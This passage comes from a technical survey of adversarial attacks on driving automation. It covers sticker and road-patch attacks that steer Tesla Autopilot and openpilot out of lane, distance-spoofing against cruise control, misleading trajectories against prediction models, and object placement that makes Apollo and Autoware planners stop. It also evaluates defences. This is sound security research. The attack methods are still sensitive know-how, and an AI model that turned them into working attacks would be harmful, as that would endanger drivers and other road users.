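LD3 also switches off where the road has no lane markings, as at many junctions. This rarely helps a FusionRipper attacker, who cannot choose where the filter becomes uncertain. Of 1,813 attacks the team examined, only 15 (0.8 per cent) reached their goal on an unmarked stretch. By contrast, the LiDAR matching attack moves the estimate mainly forwards or backwards, which barely changes the distance to the lane lines on a straight road, and the resulting errors appear in the junction. Checking for that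 attack would require landmarks that show the vehicle's position along the road, such as stop lines or signs.

The defence also does not prevent an attacker from stopping the vehicle. Shen, Won and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that even perfect detection would leave a vehicle without a reliable estimate of its position, perhaps in the middle of a motorway. Stopping in the lane is safer than driving off the road, but drivers behind have to react in time.

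Because LD3 relies on lane detection, an attacker could also target the lane detector. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defence and kept the position error small enough to avoid an alarm, but who could not push the car far enough to leave the road or enter the oncoming lane. A known attack on lane detection did not prevent a safe stop either. They did not test simultaneous attacks on the position and the lane detector, which they considered hard to carry out. If both measurements were wrong by the same amount in the same direction, their difference would be zero and LD3 would raise no alarm.

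## Lane centring and following the car ahead

Level 2 systems generally lack the stored lane maps that Level 4 systems follow, so they steer by the lane lines that a camera detects and set their speed by the estimated distance to the car ahead. Their safety depends on the camera model rarely being wrong for long, and on the driver taking over in time when it is.

### The control loop

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides lane centring into three steps. First, a neural network finds points on the left and right lane lines, and software fits a curve to each line's points. Second, a controller takes the middle of the two curves as the desired path and computes the steering angle that best keeps the car on it. Third, the steering system turns the wheels towards that angle, within a limit on how fast the angle may change. The loop repeats with the next camera image,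 taken from the car's new position, about 20 times a second in openpilot.

openpilot's network also predicts a driving path directly, as Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) explain in *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*. The planner blends the two. In simplified form,

desired path = c × lane centre + (1 − c) × predicted path

where c, between 0 and 1, is the network's confidence in the lane lines. Where the paint has worn away, c falls and the car mostly follows the predicted path.

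Adaptive cruise control handles the speed. A simple version sets the acceleration to

a = k₁(d − hv) + k₂(u − v)

where d is the distance to the car ahead, u is that car's speed, v is the car's own speed, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The term hv is the desired gap, which is 30 metres at 20 m/s if h is 1.5 seconds. The car speeds up if the gap is too long and brakes if it is too short.

Both loops correct disturbances well. If a gust pushes the car to the right, the next image shows it off centre and the controller steers back. But the loops don't correct a false measurement. If the network's output shows a left bend on a straight road, the controller treats driving straight as an error and steers left.

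### How quickly a car leaves its lane

Suppose the car's heading is wrong by only 1 degree at 29 m/s (104 km/h). It drifts sideways at

29 × sin 1° ≈ 0.5 metres per second

A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so a sideways drift averaging 0.5 metres per second takes it to the line in about 1.8 seconds. Sato and colleagues allow less room, because they include the mirrors of a Toyota RAV4. Their margins are 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road.

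Whether a driver can react in that time depends on which estimate of reaction time is used. A California handbook for commercial drivers, which Sato and colleagues cite, allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it, or 2.5 seconds in all. British guidance uses 3 seconds. A study of braking estimated the reaction time to an unexpected event at 1.20 to 1.35 seconds. With a drift of 1 degree, a driver who reacted that quickly would have about half a second left before the car crossed the line, while a driver who needed 2.5 seconds would start correcting after it had crossed.

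According to Sato and colleagues, the limit on steering changes means that one wrong camera frame can move a car travelling at 72 km/h sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. But if the steering angle grows at a steady rate, the car's heading changes with the square of the time and its sideways position with the cube, so twenty wrong frames in a row, which take one second, can move the car thousands of times as far as one.

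### Faint markings on a Tesla

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, described the first attack on a production lane-centring system. The team put white stickers in a line where the road had no lane markings, and a Tesla Model S followed the false lane into the oncoming lane. The lab found Autopilot's lane recognition robust in ordinary conditions. In a passage that Sophos quotes, the team blamed the design, which based steering decisions only on the camera's lane detection.

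In a different kind of attack, the team broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability, which allowed the break-in, with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the team reported it. The remaining findings, including the stickers, required someone to alter the car's surroundings, which Tesla called "not a realistic concern" in the statement that Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic* reproduces. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* adds that the company expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise lanes.

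Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, investigated why such small markings work. The group included members of the Tencent laboratory and used the same software version, so the two studies provide closely related evidence. They traced the weakness to the network's sensitivity to faint lines, which led it to accept marks that a driver would barely notice. A lane detector has to find worn paint in bad light, but lowering its detection threshold to do so also makes it more likely to accept false lines.

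The team did not know the network's internals, but by analysing the car's software they could feed the network altered camera images and read out the lanes it detected. They then used a search program to vary a simulated marking and find a version that was hard to see but still produced a strong lane detection. This worked in all five scenes they tried. Markings needed less contrast on clean ground than on dirty ground, where stains interfere with faint marks. They defined each marking by its physical size and position on the road instead of by pixels, so that they could reproduce it with stickers.

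In the road test, the car drove through a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop. It detected the stickers as a line, swerved 5.1 metres and continued in the oncoming lane, with nobody touching the wheel. Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not have prevented this, since the swerve took 0.918 seconds at around 40 km/h. That time is a calculation and looks too short. Moving 5.1 metres sideways from straight driving in 0.918 seconds needs an average sideways acceleration of

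2 × 5.1 / 0.918² ≈ 12 m/s²

which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 m/s² the swerve would take 1.8 seconds. A driver with fast reactions might cut it short, although the car would already have moved the first metre after 0.8 seconds.

Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention, but mentioned no plan for a fix. Jing and colleagues suggest rejecting lines that are much thinner than real ones or that turn too sharply, and checking the lane against other evidence, such as oncoming cars. A line that turns sharply at a crossroads would be a useful warning sign. A minimum width is harder to set, because worn paint can also leave a thin strip.

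### A patch designed for the whole drive

Level 2 systems are meant for roads with lane lines, where a few stickers have little effect. Sato and colleagues attacked openpilot on such roads with a large grey patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The patch leaves the real lane lines visible, so a human driver can still see the lane.

A patch optimised for a single image fails here, even with the random changes of view described earlier, because the patch steers the car and so changes how the camera sees it in later frames. If the patch makes the car turn left in the first frames, the camera then sees the patch from further left and at a different angle. A pattern that works only from the lane centre stops working as soon as it moves the car off centre, and the controller steers back. Random changes of view help little because they spread the optimisation over many views that the car will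 never have and ignore the order of the real ones.

Sato and colleagues therefore optimised the patch over the entire sequence. Starting from a recorded drive, their software computes the steering that the patch would cause, uses a model of the car's motion to find its next position, and warps the next recorded image to show the road from there. After repeating this for all frames, it improves the patch against all of them together. The aim, in simplified form, is to

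maximise Σ slope of the desired path − λ · (visibility of the patch)

where the sum runs over all frames and over points along the path, and λ sets how much faintness matters. The team used the slope of the path because parts of the steering controller do not allow the gradient calculations that such a search needs.

They tested this on 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads, attacking each clip once to the left and once to the right. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds. Depending on how faint the patch was, 97.5 to 100 per cent of the 80 attacks succeeded, and the successful ones took about 0.9 seconds on average. The next table compares the method with two simpler ones at the smallest and largest patch areas tested.

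| Method | Smallest area | Largest area |
|---|---|---|
| Patch optimised over the whole drive | 66.25% | 100% |
| Patch optimised for a single frame | 0% | 50% |
| False white lane line | 2.5% | 53.75% |

The single-frame patch used the same aim of bending the path, so the difference comes mostly from accounting for the car's movement.

These rates come from digitally altered recordings. To test a printed patch, the team built a road at 1:12 scale and pointed an openpilot camera at it. The software steered 0.9 degrees right without the patch and 24.5 degrees left with it, close to the 23.4 degrees they had predicted. With the patch, it steered 20 to 24 degrees left under all 12 lighting conditions. In every simulator run, from 18 starting positions, openpilot hit a concrete barrier in the highway scenario or an oncoming truck in the local road scenario.

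The team also drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot at 45 km/h past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They inserted the false lane data from the simulation into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection. Forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the Camry's automatic emergency braking did not intervene. It is designed to act only when a crash is almost certain, and a cardboard box may be harder for it to detect than a car. No experiment in the study combined a full-size patch with a moving car.

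Liang and colleagues traced the same attack through openpilot in a simulator. Confidence in the lane lines dropped before the car reached the patch or began to drift. As designed, the planner then relied more on the predicted path. But that path comes from the same network and image, and the patch had bent it too. The fallback helps when lane paint is missing, but it provides no independent check when something in the image is misleading.

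Liang and colleagues suggest using the early drop in confidence as an alarm, though worn paint would presumably also set it off. Sato and colleagues tried five standard image filters, but every setting that left normal driving unharmed also left the attack with a success rate of at least 99 per cent. Stored maps may be more promising. They could expose a false lane, much as lane lines can expose a false position (see the previous section), if the maker keeps maps of enough roads and the car's position estimate is accurate.

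Sato and Chen (2021) compared four major types of lane detector in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* and found that accuracy scores on standard benchmarks did not reflect how robust each type was in end-to-end driving.

### The distance to the car ahead

For cruise control, the dangerous error is overestimating the distance to the car ahead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured errors in this distance for Supercombo, the network that openpilot uses to estimate lane lines, the driving path and the distance to the car ahead. They altered the part of each recorded image that showed the car ahead and compared the network's distance estimates with those for the clean image. The table gives the average error in metres by distance to that car. Positive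 values are overestimates.

| Change to the image | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| FGSM (one optimisation step) | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack (adapts to each frame) | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Auto-PGD (many steps) | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |

Random noise has almost no effect, so the errors come from the design of the pattern. They are largest at close range, probably because a nearby car fills more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to change.

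CAP-Attack is the stealthy method among these and was designed specifically for adaptive cruise control. It targets the pixels that most affect the distance estimate, changes only the image of the car ahead, and penalises visible changes. In each new frame it starts from the previous pattern and adjusts it to the car's new size and position. The error therefore persists smoothly, which makes it harder for a safety monitor to detect than a sudden jump. Despite this stealth, the errors are only 14 to 21 per cent smaller than with Auto-PGD. However, a printed patch cannot change from frame to frame, so this kind of attack requires access to the camera images inside the vehicle.

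The recordings could not show how a car would respond to the false distances, but the cruise-control rule above gives a rough idea. The car settles at the gap where the reported distance equals the desired one. At 29 m/s and h = 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is about 44 metres, so an error of 8 metres leaves a true gap of about 35 metres, uncomfortable but not a crash. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), the desired gap is 21 metres, and the same error would bring the car to within 20 metres of the one ahead. At that range the average error rises to 34 metres, so the reported distance would stay above 21 metres and the controller would keep closing the gap. If these averages held at every moment, the attack would be more dangerous in town than on a motorway. A car that also measures the gap by radar would have a second reading to compare.

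Chen and colleagues then tested several defences. These are the average errors, again in metres, that remained under Auto-PGD:

| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Median blur | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
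| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Image repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |

Random resizing nearly removed the error at close range but made distant cars seem more than 20 metres too near. It had the same effect on images with only harmless random noise, so a car with this defence might brake for no reason in normal traffic. The diffusion model, a generative network that reconstructs a clean image, took one to two seconds per frame, during which a car at 29 m/s travels 29 to 58 metres. The simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds, which fits between two camera frames.

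Training on altered images adds no delay and performed best overall. Chen and colleagues warn that it harms accuracy at long range, citing an average error of −43 metres at 60 to 80 metres. That figure may be an anomaly, because it occurred only with random noise, and the same network had errors below 1.5 metres at that range under the three real attacks. A more serious doubt is that they appear to have tested the retrained network on images designed against the original one. Training on random noise alone cut the Auto-PGD error at close range to 7.43 metres, which suggests that any change to the network defeats much of an attack designed for the old one. An adaptive attack, designed against the retrained network, could cause considerably larger errors. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the averages, so a value near zero does not prove that individual estimates were accurate.

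### Tested versions and current software

Both Tesla studies used software version 2018.6.1. Tesla described updates that dealt with the break-in, but mentioned no change to lane detection in either of its replies. The results therefore show a weakness in a Tesla running 2018 software, but not how a current one would respond.

Sato and colleagues mainly tested openpilot 0.7.0, from December 2019, and used version 0.6.6 in the simulator. Comma has since moved most of the driving task into a single learned model. A patch that bends the lane lines detected by version 0.7.0 may fail on the newer model, but that model still steers by what a network infers from camera images. When Sato and colleagues tried their patches on three differently built openpilot networks, a patch worked at least 90 per cent of the time on the network it was designed for and 63 per cent of the time, on average, on another.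 Anyone can download openpilot's current model and try to design a new patch for it.

### What the driver can prevent

Tesla relies on drivers to take over during these attacks, and sometimes they do. Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* describes a demonstration in which a Model X swerved to follow projected lane markings and its owner braked and took control. The same article cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, and 6 per cent thought they could take a nap. In a simulator study of Autopilot cited by Sato and colleagues, 40 per cent of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system failed.

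Even an attentive driver would usually react too late to keep the car in its lane against the road patch, because 0.9 seconds is shorter than any of the reaction times above. The driver would have to take over on seeing the patch. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people images from a drive with such a patch and asked whether they would take over. With the two fainter patches, fewer than 15 per cent said they would do so 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about as many as for a plain road repair. Even with the most visible patch, fewer than 25 per cent said they would take over before it began to affect the steering. Still images in an online survey are a weak substitute for driving, and a driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the car begin to turn and resist sooner. None of these lane attacks was tested on drivers who did not expect it.

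Leaving the lane also does not always cause a crash. In the simulation by Liang and colleagues, the car moved just over a metre to the side and returned to its lane after passing the patch. A driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds will probably come to no harm if the next lane is empty, but will react too late if there is a barrier or an oncoming lorry there.

A false distance leaves more time. If a car follows 20 metres behind another at the same speed and wrongly accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs

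√(2 × 20 / 2) ≈ 4.5 seconds

to close the gap, and the driver can see the car ahead growing larger. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² while the follower accelerates, the gap is gone in 2.2 seconds, which is less than the 2.5 seconds the California handbook allows a driver to react.

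## Predicting what other road users will do

Adaptive cruise control responds to the current distance and speed of the car ahead. A Level 4 vehicle also has to predict where other road users will be, because a car now in the next lane may be in the vehicle's lane three seconds later. Its prediction module infers what each road user is about to do from a few seconds of past motion, so an attacker can exploit it by supplying misleading motion over that period.

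### From past positions to a forecast

A typical predictor takes each road user's positions over the past two or three seconds, often along with a map, and a neural network outputs positions for the next three to six. Researchers compare these with the path the road user really took. If p(t) is the predicted position at step t, s(t) the real one and T the number of steps, the two usual measures are

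average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) Σ |p(t) − s(t)|

final displacement error (FDE) = |p(T) − s(T)|

The simplest predictor assumes that every road user keeps its current velocity. Suppose a car in the next lane shifts 0.3 metres towards the self-driving vehicle's lane in 0.5 seconds. Its sideways speed is 0.6 metres per second, so the predictor places it another 1.8 metres to the side after 3 seconds. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane, its near side would then be 1.2 metres over the line, and the planner has to treat it as cutting in. If the car instead drives straight on, the errors at half-second steps are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 metres, which gives an ADE of 1.05 metres and an FDE of 1.8 metres.

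Using more past positions would reduce the sideways movement in the false forecast. A least-squares line through five positions half a second apart, with only the last one shifted, gives a sideways speed of just 0.12 metres per second, or 0.36 metres over 3 seconds. But the first half-second of a real cut-in produces the same five positions, so this predictor would also take longer to recognise one.

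### Who can supply the misleading motion

An attacker can drive a real car along a chosen path. The perception software measures the car's motion correctly, so defences against spoofing and adversarial patches have nothing to detect. An attacker can also make the perception software detect motion that never happened, for example by placing objects around a parked car.

An attacker with access to the vehicle's software can alter the predictor's input directly. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* (2023) studies attacks through the map, and argues that driving a misleading path to fool the predictor could endanger the attacker. However, someone who can rewrite data inside the vehicle could probably rewrite the forecasts too, so such an attack depends more on gaining access than on any weakness in the predictor.

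### Driving a misleading path

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to a car's recorded path that would cause the largest prediction error. To keep the paths drivable, they required the speed, acceleration and its rate of change to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. No position could move by more than 1 metre, the room a 1.7-metre-wide car has on each side in a 3.7-metre lane.

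The researchers attacked three predictors (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) on three datasets, two of city driving and one of highway driving. On average, the attack raised the mean position error over the forecast (ADE) by 167 per cent and the error at its final point (FDE) by 150 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of cases, the forecast moved in the attacker's chosen direction by more than 1.85 metres, half a lane width, which the team considers enough to affect the vehicle's decisions. The attack worked about as well using only the predictor's outputs as it did with full access to the model.

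In one example, a car drove straight beside the self-driving vehicle, but its slight movements made GRIP++ forecast a lane change. Apollo's planning rules would have required braking at 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can achieve. In another, the attack hid a real lane change, and the self-driving vehicle recognised it 2.5 seconds late.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *AdvDO* that many of these paths were not drivable after all. They called dataset statistics unreliable, noting that accelerations in nuScenes reach over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. This example is a little unfair, since Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 2.55 m/s² for nuScenes. The objection holds better for steering, because when Cao and colleagues ran the earlier method, 9 to 14 per cent of its paths turned more sharply than a car can.

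Their own method changes the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path instead of moving its positions directly. A simple model of vehicle motion then computes the positions, so a car can drive any path that stays within the limits. They tested the method on AgentFormer and Trajectron++ with nuScenes, forecasting 6 seconds of motion from the previous 2 seconds. The table gives the ADE in metres for the versions that use a map.

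| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Earlier method, original limits | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Earlier method, corrected limits | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| AdvDO, last observed state unchanged | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| AdvDO, last observed state free to change | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The corrected limits removed nearly all of the earlier method's effect, although only about one path in ten had broken the steering limit. That method shrinks the whole deviation if any part of it breaks a limit, which may explain some of the loss.

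The last two rows differ because both teams measured error against the path the car took in the original recording, which affects how to read all these errors. If the attacker's car ends the observed period half a metre further left and heading left, a forecast that continues left may be correct for that car and still count as an error. Keeping the last observed state as recorded avoids most of this problem, and error then rises by 22 per cent for AgentFormer and 32 per cent for Trajectron++, instead of 85 and 70 per cent. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) makes a related criticism and proposes attacks in which the car's later motion must also fit its original behaviour.

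A more recent attack needs less information about the predictor. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a path that already produces the wrong forecast and moves it step by step towards the normal path, checking each time only whether the forecast is still wrong. It made predictors forecast a false manoeuvre in 41 to 81 per cent of cases with shifts below 0.45 metres. However, the check uses the predicted path, and the search repeats it many times on the same scene. An attacker would need a copy of the predictor or access to its output, since nobody can replay a street scene to a passing car hundreds of times.

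### Training and smoothing

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, vehicles on the misleading paths often sped up and slowed down in ways normal drivers rarely do. The team therefore trained the predictors on randomly disturbed paths and smoothed every path before prediction. This lowered the prediction error under attack by 26 per cent, even against an attacker who knew the defence, but raised the error in normal driving by 11 per cent. The defence halved the braking in the false lane change to 6 m/s² but did not help with the hidden lane change, where the attacker's path was already smooth. A detector for unsteady acceleration caught 88 per cent of the attacks but also flagged 27 per cent of normal paths.

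Cao and colleagues retrained AgentFormer on their own attacks. Its ADE under attack fell from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, but without an attack the share of forecasts that strayed too far from the real path rose from 28.2 to 35.1 per cent. A follow-up, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), balanced accuracy under attack and on normal data better by adding realistic variations of normal driving to the training data. It reports a 46 per cent improvement under attack, with a 3 per cent loss in performance on normal data.

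### A parked car that seems to pull out

It is hard for an attacker to drive a computed path to within decimetres, and the right path depends on how the victim drives. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by leaving the attacker's car parked. They placed ordinary objects near it so that the extra LiDAR points shifted and turned the box the detector drew around the car. The predictor treated these changes as motion and forecast that the car would drive into the victim's path.

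The attack works at different speeds because predictors depend heavily on the latest observation. The team disturbed one of five past observations at a time and measured the average distance between the parked car's forecast path and the victim's planned path. For Trajectron++, this distance was 6.3 metres without an attack. It fell to 2.7 metres when they disturbed the latest observation, but only to 6.1 metres when they disturbed the one from 1.5 seconds earlier. The attacker therefore needs to produce the right error only when the victim reaches one chosen point on the road, however fast it got there.

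On 100 nuScenes scenes, the team reports that the forecast path crossed the victim's planned path in up to 63 per cent of cases. It calls this the "collision rate", though no vehicle crashed. The attacker had full knowledge of the victim's models. When the team chose the positions using Trajectron++ and tested them on AgentFormer, the rate was at most 31 per cent.

They also drove a test car past a parked Tesla at 5 and 10 km/h. The attack changed the planned path by more than 1 metre on average in 18 of 20 runs, while randomly placed objects never did. But the team fed the recorded sensor data to the driving software afterwards, so the runs show what the software would have planned, not how the car would have moved. Moving the objects 0.3 metres from their intended positions reduced the success rate to one run in five.

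The effect fades once the victim passes the chosen point, because the false observation is then no longer the latest. A car that brakes there may then drive on. *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds that self-driving software could filter out such a brief error, and proposes an attack that lasts over several frames.

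Lou and colleagues suggest checking whether a car could have turned as quickly as its box did. The largest possible change in heading between two frames is about

Δh = v · Δt · tan(θ) / L

where v is the car's speed, Δt the time between frames, θ the largest steering angle and L the distance between the axles. With L = 2.5 metres and θ = 1 radian, a car that moves half a metre between frames can turn by at most 18 degrees, yet the attacked boxes sometimes reversed direction. The check detected 44.5 per cent of the attacks and lowered the share of crossing paths from 40 to 25 per cent. PercepGuard, the motion check that had also failed against tracker hijacking, detected 4 attacks out of 400.

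### A fixed pattern that suggests movement

Designers of printed patches usually try to make them work from every angle, but *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the change of angle. A fixed pattern covering a car's body shifts the camera detector's 3D box a little further each time the victim sees the car from a new angle. Over three frames, the average shift grew from 0.12 to 0.29 to 0.52 metres. If the frames are half a second apart, like the labelled frames in nuScenes, the box drifts at 0.4 metres per second. That is two thirds of the sideways speed in the cut-in example, and it could look like the start of a lane change. The effect is similar to that of a false velocity inside the tracker, but it comes from a series of small, plausible detections.

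The team tested three camera detectors, each with two combinations of tracker, predictor and planner. On scenes not used to design the pattern, the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55.3 per cent of cases with one combination and 62.2 per cent with the other. The paper's headline figure of 87.5 per cent comes from only eight scenes with a van, and the team used those same scenes both to design the pattern and to test it.

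Even the lower figures apply to favourable conditions, because the team selected scenes in which the car was close to the victim's path and the viewing angle changed enough. They added the pattern to recorded images by computer instead of painting it on a car. A pattern designed for one detector barely affected another, with a final shift of at most 0.13 metres, so the attacker would need to know which detector the victim uses.

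### How often the plan changed

A forecast can be badly wrong without affecting the vehicle. In one test by Lou and colleagues, randomly placed objects made the parked car appear to drive off, but its forecast path posed little threat to the attacked vehicle. Cao and colleagues therefore also weighted each error by how much it matters to the planner. The weighted average displacement error (ADE) rose by 49 per cent for both predictors, while the unweighted ADE rose by 85 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other.

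The next table gives the results that go as far as the plan or the vehicle's movement.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Apollo in a simulator | Braking for a false lane change | Shown in one scenario |
| Cao and colleagues, replanning every 0.5 s | Collisions | 12 of 150 with one planner, 7 of 150 with another |
| Lou and colleagues, recorded scenes | Plans with sudden braking, acceleration or a lane change | More than half of 400 |
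| Ju and colleagues, recorded scenes | Hard braking | 55.3% and 62.2% |

Needless braking was thus common, and collisions were much rarer. New forecasts can correct old ones. When Cao and colleagues made their simulated vehicle follow a single plan for 6 seconds, the same two planners had 26 and 10 collisions. It is also harder for an attacker to keep a forecast wrong for longer. On one city dataset, Zhang and colleagues moved 53.6 per cent of single forecasts by more than half a lane, but only 22 per cent when the effect had to last 3 seconds.

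The collision counts could be too high or too low. The other cars in the simulation repeated their recorded movements and could not brake or swerve, so one of the collisions shown is a car running into the back of the stopped vehicle. The results also include no collision count for the same scenes without an attack.

### Research models and production stacks

Nearly all this evidence concerns predictors that researchers built and trained on public data. Every experiment here that names its models includes Trajectron++, which dates from 2020, and that is true even of the two experiments from 2026. The exception to research-built predictors is the one in Apollo 6.0, which uses 2 seconds of positions at ten per second. Zhang and colleagues made it forecast a false lane change in a simulator, and the Apollo vehicle braked. This shows that the weakness is not confined to research models, but one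 scenario is not enough to establish a success rate.

Production stacks may be less vulnerable than the models tested. Level 4 vehicles carry detailed maps, and adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its ADE under attack by 31 per cent, because the forecast then depended less on the positions that the attacker controls. Trajectron++ also predicts several paths with probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues used only the most likely one. A planner that considers all of them might already allow for a cut-in, so a falsely predicted one would change its plan less.

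Whether attacks through perception succeed also depends on the processing before prediction. *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, argues that prediction and planning modules do not check what perception passes to them. A stack that combines several sensors could correct a shifted box before it reaches the predictor, but neither Lou and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues tested their attacks on such a stack. Sensor fusion would not stop an attacker who drives a real car along a misleading path, because all the sensors would correctly detect the same motion.

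## Planning and attacks that make the car stop

The planner decides how the vehicle should respond to the predicted movements of other road users. It can make bad decisions even when its inputs are correct. In 2022, researchers showed that a few ordinary objects beside an empty lane could make the Apollo and Autoware planners stop the vehicle permanently, even though the planners had each object's true position.

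### Choosing a manoeuvre

Planning usually has three layers. Route planning picks the roads to the destination. Behaviour planning picks the next manoeuvre, such as cruising, stopping, yielding or changing lane. Local planning computes the exact trajectory.

The behaviour layer in Apollo and in Autoware's rule-based planner is a set of hand-written checks. To keep cruising, Apollo checks that the lane ahead is wide enough. At a pedestrian crossing, it checks whether anyone is close to its path or moving towards the vehicle. At a four-way stop, it lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits until they have gone. Before a lane change, it checks that no nearby vehicle occupies the target lane. If something stationary blocks a single-lane road, the planner has to distinguish a parked lorry, which it may pass by borrowing the oncoming lane, from the end of a traffic queue,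 where it should wait.

Most of these checks compare a distance with a threshold, and designers have good reason to set the thresholds cautiously. Suppose a person at the kerb will step out with probability p, a collision costs C and a needless stop costs S. Stopping is the cheaper choice if

p · C > (1 − p) · S

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever the probability p of a collision if it continues exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The planners use fixed safety distances rather than computing this threshold, but the effect is similar. Ziwen Wan, a researcher quoted in Carrier Management (2022), said that designers build planners with "an abundance of caution" but that the result can be overly conservative.

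### A stop without a reason

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning weakness it calls semantic denial of service. An attacker uses a harmless scene to make a normal driving decision overly cautious, so the vehicle stops or abandons a manoeuvre it needs to complete its trip. The table compares this attack with other reasons for a stop.

| Situation | Perception's output | Planner program | Stop justified by the real scene? |
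|---|---|---|---|
| A box lies in the lane | Correct | Runs normally | Yes |
| A laser adds a false car to the LiDAR scan | Wrong | Runs normally | No |
| The planner crashes | Correct | Fails | Yes, because nothing is planning the path |
| A box lies beside the lane | Correct | Runs normally | No |

Only the last row is semantic denial of service. Better sensors would not prevent it, because they would only confirm that the box is there. A monitor for crashed modules would not detect it.

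Wan and colleagues assume that the attacker can only add common objects and road users, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians on the pavement or cars that obey the traffic rules. They suggest that a company might do this to damage a competitor, or someone might block the road outside a police or fire station.

### Two boxes beside an empty lane

The first case concerns Apollo's check of the lane width. The planner starts with the lane's left and right edges as the limits of the free space, then moves them inwards where necessary to keep the vehicle at least 0.4 metres from each stationary obstacle. If the remaining width is less than 2.11 metres, the default vehicle width, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

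Suppose two boxes stand just outside a lane 2.7 metres wide, one on each side. The remaining width is

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

which is too narrow, so the planner reports a blocked lane although the lane is empty. On a single-lane road it has no alternative and the vehicle stops permanently. Without the boxes, the same planner would drive on.

Apollo requires a gap of 2.91 metres between the boxes, so boxes outside the lane can block only unusually narrow lanes. Autoware had a similar check with a margin of 1.2 metres on each side of the car, so a car 2 metres wide would need a gap of 4.4 metres. Even a highway lane is typically only 3.6 metres wide. Boxes outside an ordinary lane could therefore block it on Autoware.

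### Searching for needless stops

Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically. It is a fuzzer, a program that runs software on many altered inputs and looks for failures. Fuzzers normally look for software crashes, but a needless stop does not crash the software, so the team first had to define which stops count as failures.

They did this with planning invariants, rules of the form

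if every object in the scene meets its condition, the planner must not give up the manoeuvre

A stationary object meets its condition if it is entirely off the road, meaning that |l| > w/2 for every corner of the object, where l is the corner's sideways distance from the lane centre and w is the lane width. A pedestrian must stay off the road and not head towards it. A vehicle must either follow at a safe distance or keep to a lane that the self-driving car does not need. The team derived the conditions from common driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook, and wrote invariants for eight situations, among them lane following, lane changes, junctions and parking.

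PlanFuzz places objects at random, moves any that break a condition to a permitted position, and then gives the vehicles and pedestrians lawful movements. Like a genetic algorithm, it keeps the most promising scenes, changes their objects slightly and swaps objects between scenes.

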